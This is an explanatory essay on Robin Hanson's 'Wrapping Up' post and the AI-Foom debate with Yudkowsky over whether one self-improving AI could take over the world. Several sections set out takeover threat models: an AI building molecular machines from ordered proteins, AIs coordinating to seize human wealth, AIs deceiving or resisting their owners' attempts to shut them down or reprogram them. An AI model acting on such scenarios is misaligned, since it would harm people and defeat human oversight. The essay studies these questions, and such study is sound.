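# Robin Hanson's "Wrapping Up" (2008): his position near the end of the AI-Foom debate

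## What was the debate that "Wrapping Up" summed up?

"Wrapping Up" is a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, published on 7 December 2008, near the end of his long debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two disagreed about how AI would surpass humans. Yudkowsky thought that one machine might well improve itself quickly enough to take over the world before anyone stopped it. Hanson expected growth to be very fast by historical standards, but spread across many projects and firms and restrained by property, law and liability.

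Yudkowsky worried about "foom", in which a single AI grows suddenly, and largely by its own means, from weak to strong enough to take over the world. This is also called a local hard takeoff. "Hard" refers to the speed, and "local" to the degree to which the rapid growth happens inside one project instead of across a whole economy. (He and Hanson sometimes used "foom" for any very rapid growth, including that of a whole economy.) Neither man invented the idea. Yudkowsky credited I. J. Good, who in 1965 proposed an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart machine makes itself smarter and is then better able to do so again. Yudkowsky's later report on the subject opens with Good's paper.

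Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia, but he had also worked in AI research, from 1984 to 1993 according to the magazine Reason. Yudkowsky had no doctorate and worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. According to its *About* page, it began in November 2006 as a group project on how to bring beliefs closer to reality, and although it had a few dozen authors, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. About fifty of the posts make up the debate, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints them together.

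The blog's theme influenced the argument. Both men took seriously a theorem by Robert Aumann, which holds that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's estimates (and know that these are known) must end up with the same estimate. A lasting disagreement therefore embarrassed them, and they spent many posts looking for its source. "Wrapping Up" partly reports on that search.

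Hanson took AI seriously. In June 2008 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that he expected a break in history more dramatic than those that farming and industry brought, and that machine intelligence could cause it. He measured such breaks by how long a growing quantity such as world output takes to double. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years and thought it could soon fall to between a week and a month. A notice at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson against foom but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

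### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson later dated the debate from June 2008, but the concentrated exchange began on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", which asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist. If tools of type A help to improve type B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A, all three can get better together. Such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that were strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool is an imaginary company that believes it has found another. It plans to spend millions pushing its tools through the cycle, keep the main improvements to itself, and expand into the wider economy only when its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the reader that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

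The business plan describes foom with a firm in place of the AI, so anyone who dismisses the plan but believes in foom needs to explain why an AI would be different.

The next day Hanson added the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart then led a skilled team that did much of what he had described, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any group ever had a head start on tools that improve tools, this one did. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the team. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users and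 which no small team can supply alone.

Yudkowsky answered on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work of inventing better tools. If people expect cutting and pasting to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but overestimate tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into fighting the typewriter, the real gain is 2 per cent. The hard part happens in the brain, where the software can't help. A team also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds its overall progress by half a per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that an UberTool would be "a different story" if it was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual labour done by the outside world.

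The reply does more to explain why Engelbart failed than to show that an AI would succeed. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) supposed that writing is 2 per cent of research and that the thinking inside an AI would be 90 per cent. He asked whether the AI's loop would not fizzle out too, once everything else became the bottleneck. Making 2 per cent of a job instantaneous makes the whole job about 1.02 times as fast, while doing the same to 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast. Ten times is still a limit, and Yudkowsky needs the AI to get past it by taking over the remaining tenth as well. Häggström was not sure how conclusively Yudkowsky had answered Hanson on this, and the doubt seems fair.

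### What they agreed on, and the two probabilities

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he took to be common ground. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. Long-term trends suggested what might happen, but not strongly. Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligences "friendly".

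Two days earlier, Hanson had used the word "unfriendly" in a post about how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead of the losers, as if it simply meant "dominant". Yudkowsky objected that by Friendly AI he meant an AI designed so that its values are good and stay good as it improves itself, and that such an AI could be far more powerful than everyone else without harming anybody. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

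Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed that there were two feasible routes to machine intelligence. Programmers could write "hand-coded" AI directly, using a few big insights and many little ones. Or engineers could copy a particular human brain into software, creating a whole-brain emulation, or "em". Yudkowsky thought hand-coding was more likely to succeed first, but Hanson bet modestly on emulation. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coding was many decades from success, while reasonable trend projections put emulation about two to six decades away.

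Ems also suited his picture of a future with many competitors. He wrote on 22 November that dozens of groups would try once a billion dollars could buy a 1 per cent chance of success, and that he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Carl Shulman, a guest author in the debate, replied that the leader could scan a few experts who shared an ideology and copy them by the million, creating a more cohesive workforce than any before it. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. But Shulman had also pointed out that an owner could test the copies exhaustively and restore them from saved versions, which nobody can do with twins.

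The largest disagreement was about foom itself. Hanson asked how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%", so the second figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. In his printed reply to the post, Yudkowsky corrected Hanson on who invented the idea but did not comment on the number. Elsewhere in the debate, he preferred to make only qualitative predictions. Kaj Sotala, in a later summary of the debate, gives the figure as Yudkowsky's own.

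In practice, the two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggests. Hanson never denied that a 1 per cent chance of losing the world would justify a good deal of research. When he and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time live, he told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody ought to be working on that possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

Hanson and Yudkowsky reached their numbers by different methods. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth because many researchers had tested them on many cases, and he thought Yudkowsky needed to show why home-made concepts should count for more. Yudkowsky explained his own approach in "The Weak Inside View", a post of the same date that discusses Hanson's earlier argument from historical growth rates. He agreed that when a problem resembles many earlier ones, the record of those cases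 is a better guide than reasoning about the problem directly. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, people only end up disagreeing over which earlier cases are similar, so it is better to think about the causes and settle for loose conclusions. His example was Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth of computing power. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend, so in his view it is a poor guide to what happens once much faster minds do the engineering. Hanson himself was unsure that his trends would hold, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical series of growth rates would not continue roughly as before.

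### The post, its sequel and the ebook

By early December the argument had moved to whether AIs built by different teams could trade what they had learned, and Hanson was running out of time to continue. "Wrapping Up" begins with cooperation. Hanson writes that people cooperate on the largest scales because they dislike risk, because conflict destroys the resources they would fight over, and because institutions such as property rights enforce good bargains. He expects AI developers to rely on similar arrangements and to show that they can pay for any harm their creations do. He then restates the danger as he understands Yudkowsky to see it, a single AI that goes within a few weeks from unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, with values that nobody could have predicted from its weaker self. He finds Yudkowsky's mathematics of growth unpersuasive because it leaves out too many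 of the things that slow real growth. But he calls locality the "real sticking point", and explains it by distinguishing a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the small modular features that can accumulate and that developers can share. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, the whole sector may grow very quickly without one project pulling far ahead, so foom needs many powerful insights into architecture, found in quick succession. Hanson ends by asking what evidence there is for such insights, and why Yudkowsky, if he has revolutionary clues, can't share them.

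Hanson and Yudkowsky kept debating after "Wrapping Up". Yudkowsky replied on 8 December that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that resembled human beings and never got faster or smarter. On 10 December Hanson published "What Core Argument?", complaining that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument when there was not much there. He quoted his paragraph on growth from three days before and pressed the question about architecture again. The next day Yudkowsky listed his positions and allowed for a longer timetable, saying his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

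MIRI published the collected debate as a free ebook in 2013. It runs to about 730 pages, mostly in chronological order, and includes the two authors' own comments after each post. "Wrapping Up" is chapter 46 of 62. The editors placed it in the part called "Main Sequence" and opened the "Conclusion" with "What Core Argument?", which is fair given how little "Wrapping Up" settled.

The later chapters continue the dispute. One is a transcript of the 2011 rematch, held at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He gave the result little weight because contrarians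 usually gain in such votes. Sotala's summary covers both the blog debate and the rematch. Häggström called it competent and fair but thought it added very little. He praised the last chapter more. It is Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which puts the case more rigorously and has a section on local versus distributed explosions. Hanson wrote about the debate again in 2014, according to LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's half of the old blog.

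## Why did Hanson doubt that one AI could outgrow everyone else?

### Growth

Hanson expected extraordinary growth. In "Wrapping Up" he wrote that historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition, sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to a world growth rate 100 to 1,000 times higher. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, it would then double about every 55 days at the lower rate and every five and a half days at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in a year. A later recap by Hanson, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is a little more cautious. It describes a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

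Yudkowsky's single AI would have to grow much faster still, and Hanson found the mathematics behind this idea, which starts from compound interest, unpersuasive. In "Sustained Strong Recursion", posted two days before "Wrapping Up", Yudkowsky imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The friend's total earnings still rise in a straight line, slightly steeper than before. If he reinvests the payments, they rise exponentially. Yudkowsky used "recursion" to describe this change, in which growth that used to depend only on time comes to depend on how much has already accumulated.

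He then applied the idea to Moore's Law. In his example, computer speed grows exponentially while human engineers do the research, and then the engineers become software running on the chips they design. Each doubling of speed still takes them the same amount of thinking, but faster chips let them finish it in less calendar time. If y is their accumulated thinking time and t is calendar time, then dy/dt = e^y in suitable units. The solution is y = -ln(C - t), where the constant C depends on the starting point, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. If speed instead doubles in discrete steps, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the total never exceeds three years.

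Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity. Physical limits would stop it, and he said the whole scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He wanted to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. If somebody gave Intel's human engineers chips from ten years ahead, he guessed, the 18-month doubling time might shrink to 17. If the software engineers got chips six doublings ahead, their progress in calendar time would become 64 times as fast. (Hanson remarked that the chip expert Jed Harris seemed to disagree about how little Intel depended on its own latest chips.)

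Hanson thought the economy was full of feedback loops. A larger population contains more inventors. Cheaper transport lets people specialise more, and some of them specialise in improving transport. Usually dozens of factors change together and form several such loops, yet the result is exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. One basic reason he gave is that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. A model in which two factors speed each other up and nothing slows either of them can easily produce infinite growth. Hanson argued that a real foom would need a loop much stronger than everything that works against it.

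The disagreement is easier to see in a simpler, purely illustrative equation. Let A be an AI's capability and dA/dt = A^p, where p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further gains, after accounting for everything that slows progress. All three cases below start at A = 1.

| p | Solution | A at t = 5 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1 + t/10)^10 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | e^t | 148 | 22,026 |
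| 1.1 | 1/(1 - t/10)^10 | 1,024 | infinite |

Every row contains a feedback loop, so we can conclude very little from the presence of one. The outcome depends on whether p is above 1, and a small difference in p near 1 has enormous effects.

Yudkowsky took this sensitivity to mean that once an AI starts to redesign itself, its progress should either stop or explode. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow, he argued, would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He called this narrow middle path the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He considered stopping a real possibility, since a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run) can optimise itself once and then never improve again, and Eurisko, a 1980s program that modified its own rules of thumb, also stalled.

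Hanson thought this sounded like a bad business plan. A start-up might survey many models of demand, find that demand either fizzles or explodes in nearly all of them, and conclude that even a 0.1 per cent chance of an explosion justifies the investment. But very few million-dollar investments return billions, no matter how many models allow it. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would fizzle, but noted that Microsoft and Google exist. He added that many of the things that slow human economies, such as poor incentives and the difficulty of running large organisations, would not apply inside a single mind.

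The world economy has grown steadily and stayed close to the middle path for a long time, which counts against the view that this path is nearly impossible. Yudkowsky's explanation was that human brains had stayed the same throughout. That is reasonable, but it implies only that the curve will change once minds can redesign themselves, not in which direction. Yudkowsky's own *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by using its earlier gains to improve itself further, as a set of open questions.

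### "Unvetted" abstractions

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which concepts to trust when thinking about growth. In "Test Near, Apply Far" Hanson argued that inventing new theories is far too easy, so people should test them where evidence is plentiful before applying them to the distant future. Economists had done this with their growth models, but he called Yudkowsky's own concepts unvetted.

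Yudkowsky answered that the same data can support more than one concept. Chip speed might grow exponentially with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking. Both descriptions fit the record equally well while all the researchers are human. Their predictions differ only when the researchers speed up, which is the case he and Hanson were arguing about.

Hanson offered his 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", as an example of an approach he found promising. It used a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky complained that its machine workers got cheaper but never faster than humans. Hanson explained that the simplest economic models use one number for the total quantity of labour, which combines how many workers there are with how fast they think. Yudkowsky doubted that the two were interchangeable, because ten thousand researchers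 can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. An owner whose chips become a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or mix the two. The owner will pick whatever works best, so the gain must be at least as large as from running the same researchers faster. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat research labour differently from other labour in this respect.

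Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models treated minds as "little black boxes", with no way to enlarge the brain or rewrite its software. Hanson replied that he had discussed communities of sped-up ems, and that any usable forecasting model must leave out detail. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" he added that economists have many models of products that improve, and he thought bigger brains and better software would fit into them as mind parts that AIs buy and sell. He wrote that how easy those parts are to improve, and how much they add, "is exactly the debate we've been having".

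Yudkowsky was right to ask for an even-handed standard, since nobody had tested the 1998 model on machine minds either. Hanson's later version of the argument is more modest and harder to answer. In "Foom Debate, Again" (2013), he denied believing in "one true analogy" and called past growth a useful but weak guide. He said that dozens of factors had come and gone or changed in importance over the last few million years, but growth had suddenly become much faster and stayed that way only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, and he thought one would need some reason to believe it was unusually likely to have such an effect before expecting foom from it.

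### Locality

Hanson argued that even very fast growth need not favour one AI over the rest. In "Wrapping Up" he imagines a large community of AI developers with real customers, most of whom follow common architecture standards and share content. Their AIs improve mainly by accumulating more and better content, at a rate that depends on how much content already exists, and architecture has only a minor influence. The whole industry might then grow very quickly, but a project that left this community would lose access to most of what made the other AIs better.

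Three weeks earlier, Hanson had listed factors that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. A few crucial design choices widen the gap, while information leaks and shared standards narrow it. The earliest successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, including how differently the competitors are designed.

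That addition became his main objection. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 could get raw data for a new program, but could not buy knowledge that another program had already processed. If two AIs with identical code each see an apple and form their own concept of it, they will store whatever they later learn about apples in what are, in effect, two different languages. The problem is much worse if their architectures also differ. An AI would find it far easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with different code, so its gains would tend not to spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky allowed that very sophisticated AIs could overcome the barrier, but he thought that AIs able to understand and adapt each other's improvements would already be able to do AI research, so a foom should have begun by then.

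He also doubted that the industry would consist of specialists. A human skill such as biological research draws on the whole mind, so an AI that could do that job as well as a human could probably learn many others. He compared a world of narrow but humanlike AIs to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

Hanson answered on 6 December, in "Shared AI Wins", that almost every new technology begins in a "dizzying variety" of styles and then converges on one that later looks obvious. He gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as examples of styles that lost. Yudkowsky had based his case on the designs he saw at conferences on general AI. Hanson thought visionaries at such an early stage would naturally choose incompatible approaches, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards. He added that an AI would need a great deal of content,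 and that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

The reply shows that incompatibility in 2008 was weak evidence about a mature industry, but not that the industry would have time to mature before one project took off, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

Hanson's favourite example of shared content was Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, which Hanson found plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only sentences about the world. He suggested testing a program by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer, he argued, would play just as well. Hanson answered that a person who heard every word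 replaced by a random one couldn't hold a conversation either, so the test was a poor measure of what somebody knows.

The comments under "Shared AI Wins" suggest that part of this disagreement was over what to call content and what to call architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said that it does, but that its genes also encode a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, which he counted as content. Yudkowsky replied that he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with less of this information built in at the start. Yet a few days later he counted something very similar as architecture, namely the knowledge that one should look for causes in the environment. Hanson's definitions don't help much to settle the matter, because he defined architecture as a system's "most important" features and then asked readers to imagine that it mattered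 little. He presumably meant that a system depends on its architecture but improves mostly in other ways.

In 2010 Hanson explained his view better by comparing minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised, and nobody understands in depth why it works so well. In principle someone could discover a theory of cities, use it to build a vastly better city and conquer the world with the profits. Hanson argued that people don't worry about this because they believe cities work by getting a lot of details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

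### Twenty insights, or twenty orders of magnitude

If Hanson was right about details, a foom would need an unusual supply of big ideas. To estimate how many, he imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness and so giving it just enough power to find the next. Together they would make the AI about a million (2^20) times as effective, which Hanson wrote would be "nowhere near enough".

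Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson explained the scale he had in mind. He guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go, in about a week, from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He called this sixty doublings, though twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66. Either way, the AI would have to double its capability every two or three hours.

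Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology (here, machines that build things molecule by molecule). He expected programmers to need some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and by some more after that. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. Hanson dismissed that much growth as far too small, but it is the top of Yudkowsky's range for the most important stretch, from the critical point to nanotechnology.

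Hanson and Yudkowsky were measuring different things. Hanson said he meant total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". The world's population is nearly ten orders of magnitude larger than one person, so an AI that could overpower everyone would need about that many times one person's capacity, and he assumed it would start far below one person. For its total growth to reach twenty orders of magnitude, it would have to start about ten orders below one person. Yudkowsky counted growth only from the critical point, and he was thinking of the quality and speed of thought. He said scientists spend so much of their effort on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting such flaws alone would make "the cognitive part" of science a thousand times as fast.

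This makes Hanson's arithmetic a weaker refutation, but Yudkowsky still needed to explain how better thinking would give an AI power over the physical world. He suggested that the AI could order custom proteins from laboratories over the internet and use them to build its first molecular machines. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

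Yudkowsky was willing to allow two years for a foom. Over that time, even Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude would need a doubling only every 11 days, and six orders would need one every 37. Both doubling times fall within the range of five and a half to 55 days that Hanson's own forecast implies for the world economy. On that timetable, Hanson could no longer object to the speed itself, but he could still object that one project would be doing all the growing.

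Whether one AI could outgrow everyone else depends on whether enough large insights exist, and Hanson wanted evidence that they did. In AI research he saw a few old ideas about architecture, endlessly rearranged. On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that he had exhausted himself the day before by asking how much of the AI problem came down to large insights. He then described the defects of the human brain, which Hanson took as his answer. Hanson objected that a badly designed brain may leave room for improvement without making the improvements easy to find. Anyone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy, he said, without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky replied that the paragraphs about the brain were not about that question. The next day he wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insights, but the post expressly listed his views without defending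 them.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a few design changes can have enormous effects came from evolution. The human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar overall structure, yet humans can do vastly more with it. In his 2011 summary, "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson gave most of the credit to culture. Language and free hands let humans pass on and accumulate what they learned, and culture brings only small benefits until a species can support enough of it. This is a serious alternative, although a brain that can learn a language is itself a change of design. In the same summary, he also argued that although fast chips and self-modifying code give AIs an advantage over human brains, every AI team would have them, which counts against much of Yudkowsky's case.

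## What did Hanson think would keep powerful AIs from harming people?

Even if no single AI outgrew the rest, people would still have to live among many powerful ones. The first half of "Wrapping Up" explains why Hanson expected this to be fairly safe. Humans evolved to cooperate in pairs and small groups by forming bonds, but bonds are of little use among millions of strangers, who rely instead on property rights and a shared interest in avoiding conflict. Neither requires the parties to care about each other, so Hanson expected both to work for AIs too.

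### Children, horses and pit bulls

Hanson draws his examples from ordinary life. He raises his own children because they share his values, and he teaches other people's children for a salary. People raise horses because others pay for them, expecting the horses to "cooperate as slaves". An owner may trust a pit bull, but Hanson thinks the neighbours should put up with it only if the owner can pay for any injuries.

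AI developers would likewise plan to benefit from their creations, whether by controlling them directly, by dealing with them through institutions such as property rights, or by giving them cooperative values. Like the dog's owner, they should have to show they can pay for plausible harm, perhaps by buying insurance. Developers and insurers who feared a large claim would test for ways the AI might cause one, and would slow development if the tests required it. Hanson suggested that developers who feared a rival would succeed first and leave them with nothing could exchange shares, so that the losers owned part of the winner, or share certain kinds of information.

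Liability has an obvious weakness. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt whoever was liable, or leave no working court to order the payment. Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) addresses this problem by proposing heavy damages for near misses. Liability would be strict, so developers would pay however careful they had been, as the owner of a pet tiger does. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers fixed in advance (M above zero, F above one), and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception and an AI fighting its owners for control. If H is $9 million, M is $1 million and F is 2, a case with no warning signs costs the developer $10 million and a case with all eight costs $2.56 billion.

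Yudkowsky said he could see this helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong post, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

The scheme works only if near misses happen, and people notice them, before a disaster. Hanson argued that a foom needs such an unusual combination of features that there should be many near misses for every full foom. But in the scenario he attributed to Yudkowsky in 2008, the AI was never both weak and visible, so the first insurance claim might come too late. Insurers must also understand the danger, and Hanson read Yudkowsky as worrying that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate it. An insurer who does that will charge too little and ask for too few tests.

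### Why would AIs leave humans alone?

Hanson preferred a future of ems, software copies of human brains, and thought they would not exterminate humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept peace among ems. In the comments under the post, he and Yudkowsky argued about whether this would also protect people from AIs. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had passed over the weakest point of his case, because it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that they won't, as a group, race ahead of humans. Unless the AIs had some built-in drive to value people, he wrote, they would gain a great deal by writing the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and would find this trivially easy to coordinate. Hanson replied that large-scale coordination depends on institutions, so AIs would have to preserve theirs, and that it is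 "far from easy" to exterminate humans while doing so. He also asked why an AI that nobody had designed to be friendly must be completely selfish.

Yudkowsky believed that human economies rely on a sense of honour, and that truly selfish people would have to spend vastly more on policing each other. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" Hanson answered that economists usually model people as selfish already, and can hardly tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He thought selfish creatures might spend somewhat more on policing, but a global economy could survive. He added that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove that they were honest or committed to a deal.

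Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant selfish creatures with limited attention, like humans. An AI, he said, could watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He feared even a foom shared among many AIs because they would have "no trouble coordinating" to cut humans out. Both men expected AIs to cooperate well with each other, and each thought this supported his own side. Hanson's suggestion about revealing minds helps Yudkowsky's case, since AIs that can check each other's honesty directly need the courts and contracts that also protect humans less.

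In "Two Visions of Heritage" Hanson wrote that future AIs would probably enforce limited rights, for instance to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Those rights would give even unproductive "ancients" left over from an earlier age a tiny fraction of an enormous income, which he thought would be plenty. He thought AIs would not enforce laws that gave a few ancients most of the world's income, just as nobody today would enforce a system that let a few consortiums own every word and charge for its use.

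Yudkowsky asked Hanson to describe, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system and what they would be thinking as they did it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. It was a good question because Hanson had granted that AIs would stop enforcing property rights that cost them too much, and he needed to explain why they would stop enforcing large claims but keep enforcing small ones.

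Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly want neighbours who respect their property. He wrote that humans would be safe if robots used "the same law" with people as with each other.

A made-up example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose AIs own 99 per cent of the world's wealth and humans own 1 per cent. The AIs would gain one percentage point by seizing the human share. If the seizure destroyed trust among the AIs and started a war that wiped out a fifth of all wealth, they would end up with 80 per cent of the original total instead of 99. On average, they gain from the seizure only if the chance of such a war is below 5 per cent. This risk can protect humans even if the AIs don't care about them, and the smaller the human share, the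 less the AIs gain by taking it. But the protection disappears if the AIs are confident that robbing humans won't disturb the peace among themselves.

Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which began from her doubts about Hanson's claim, gives the best reasons for thinking that robbing humans would disturb the peace. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without alerting those who would punish the plot, and everyone invited has a reason to report it. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so many on the winning side should worry about being the next victims. Neither reason depends on human kindness. Both are weaker, however, when an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, because the plotters can guess who will join them without discussing it, and the winners can treat the robbery as a special case. The line between humans and AIs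 is extremely obvious. Grace therefore wanted a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures to blur it, and thought it would be terrible to give humans and AIs different laws.

Yudkowsky has continued to press this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The page compares an AI that takes human property to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen. Nobody concludes that the farmer will steal from other farmers. Its other example is an imagined city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and where humans would soon be in charge. The mice example is a poor match for Hanson's argument, since he had already said that nobody would enforce laws giving most income to the ancients. The hen example fits better because it shows how a creature can respect property within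 its own group but not the property of outsiders.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai quotes Hanson's retirement passage and replies that AIs may be able to merge into a single agent by combining their goals. They would then not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, including the laws that also protect people. In *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* Hanson dismissed the idea that all advanced AIs would merge as quite implausible. He may be right, but Yudkowsky's objection requires only that the AIs agree to exclude humans and trust each other afterwards.

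Trading with AIs is another way to give them a reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. If AIs are merely property, their owners will want to switch off or reprogram any that have the wrong goals, the AIs will want to resist, and each side does best by striking first. Regular trade makes peace worth more to both. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything may hire them, just as a lawyer who is good at tax returns may pay an accountant because her own hours are worth more doing legal work. In their example, an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it can save the chips for finding primes.

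This makes Hanson's institutions more attractive to AIs. But Salib and Goldstein rely on humans having something to sell, and Hanson's retirees have almost nothing to sell. An AI short of energy would have little reason to hire people, who need energy to live. In an online discussion of the article, Salib conceded that "we may be doomed" if covering the Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest way to get what the AI lacked. Salib and Goldstein also accept that the incentives could fail if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Hanson in 2008.

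### Friendly AI as an act of war

Hanson thought Yudkowsky had arrived at a drastic plan because he had ruled out all of these protections. If one AI could take over the world with little help, only its own values would keep it from treating people as mere raw materials. As Hanson described the plan, Yudkowsky wanted to design a theoretically clean architecture whose values would stay almost provably predictable as the AI grew stronger, design a robust set of good values for it, and persuade AI developers to adopt both.

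Hanson objected that most people who thought such a plan could succeed would see its announcement as "an act of war", however benevolent the AI's values were supposed to be. But he added that Yudkowsky should go ahead anyway if he was sure. He also said the plan seemed urgent mainly because so few people agreed with Yudkowsky. If most AI researchers shared Yudkowsky's fears, he thought, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

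Hanson thought the scenario would be less worrying if manufacturing were less local, presumably because an AI that needs factories and suppliers all over the world can't easily act alone. It would also be less worrying if surveillance technology were stronger, or if intelligence consisted of many separate abilities, since a breakthrough in one would not produce the others. Hanson also saw less to fear in a world of ems (whole brain emulations). AIs would have less of a hardware advantage over ems than over humans, and developers could model AI architectures on those of ems, which would make it easier to match the AIs' values to human ones.

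Yudkowsky objected strongly to the talk of war, and to Hanson's description of the finished AI as "a God to rule us all". In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he insisted that the programmers would have the AI work out what the whole human species would want after thinking its values through, rather than choosing the AI's values themselves. The AI would then act on whatever had the most coherent support. He hoped the AI would set up better rules for the world and fade into the background, but said he was not allowed to program even that preference into it. He thought the work would be extraordinarily hard, because testing could not guarantee that the AI had the right values, and the guarantee would have to survive a billion rounds of self-modification.

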